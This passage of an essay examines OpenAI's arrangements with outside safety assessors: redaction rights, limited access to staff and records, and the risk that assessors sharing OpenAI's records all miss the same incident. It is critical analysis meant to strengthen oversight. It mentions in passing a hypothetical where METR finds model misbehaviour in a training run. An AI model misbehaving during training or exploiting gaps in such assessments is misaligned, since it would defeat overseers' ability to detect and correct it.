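Only Goodfire's main assignment is to read model internals. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work could still make models safer, but it gives outsiders weaker evidence than an assessment written for them would.

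OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an OpenAI employee, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish it, unless it can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights to request redactions and a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can reveal whether these restrictions affected its conclusions, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

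Critics told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the assessors' access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

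In a key comparison, national laboratories measure the same object without seeing one another's results. OpenAI's assessors have different assignments, so if METR finds misbehaviour in one training run and Apollo finds nothing wrong with the incentives in another, their findings do not conflict. Dividing the work makes sense because four assignments cover more than one, but it does not show how often a competent assessor would get the wrong answer.

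All four assessors also rely on OpenAI for much of their evidence. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's requests for further access, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. If an incident is missing from OpenAI's records, all four assessors could miss it. Their clean reports would then agree because they share a source, as satellite measurements do when they rely on the same faulty weather forecast.

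When Anthropic redacted evidence, METR kept the conclusions it had drawn from it, much as a laboratory in a key comparison cannot withdraw a poor result. But METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot judge whether METR chose the right one. A second assessor who saw the same evidence and committed to a conclusion before reading METR's could at least show whether another expert would have chosen differently.
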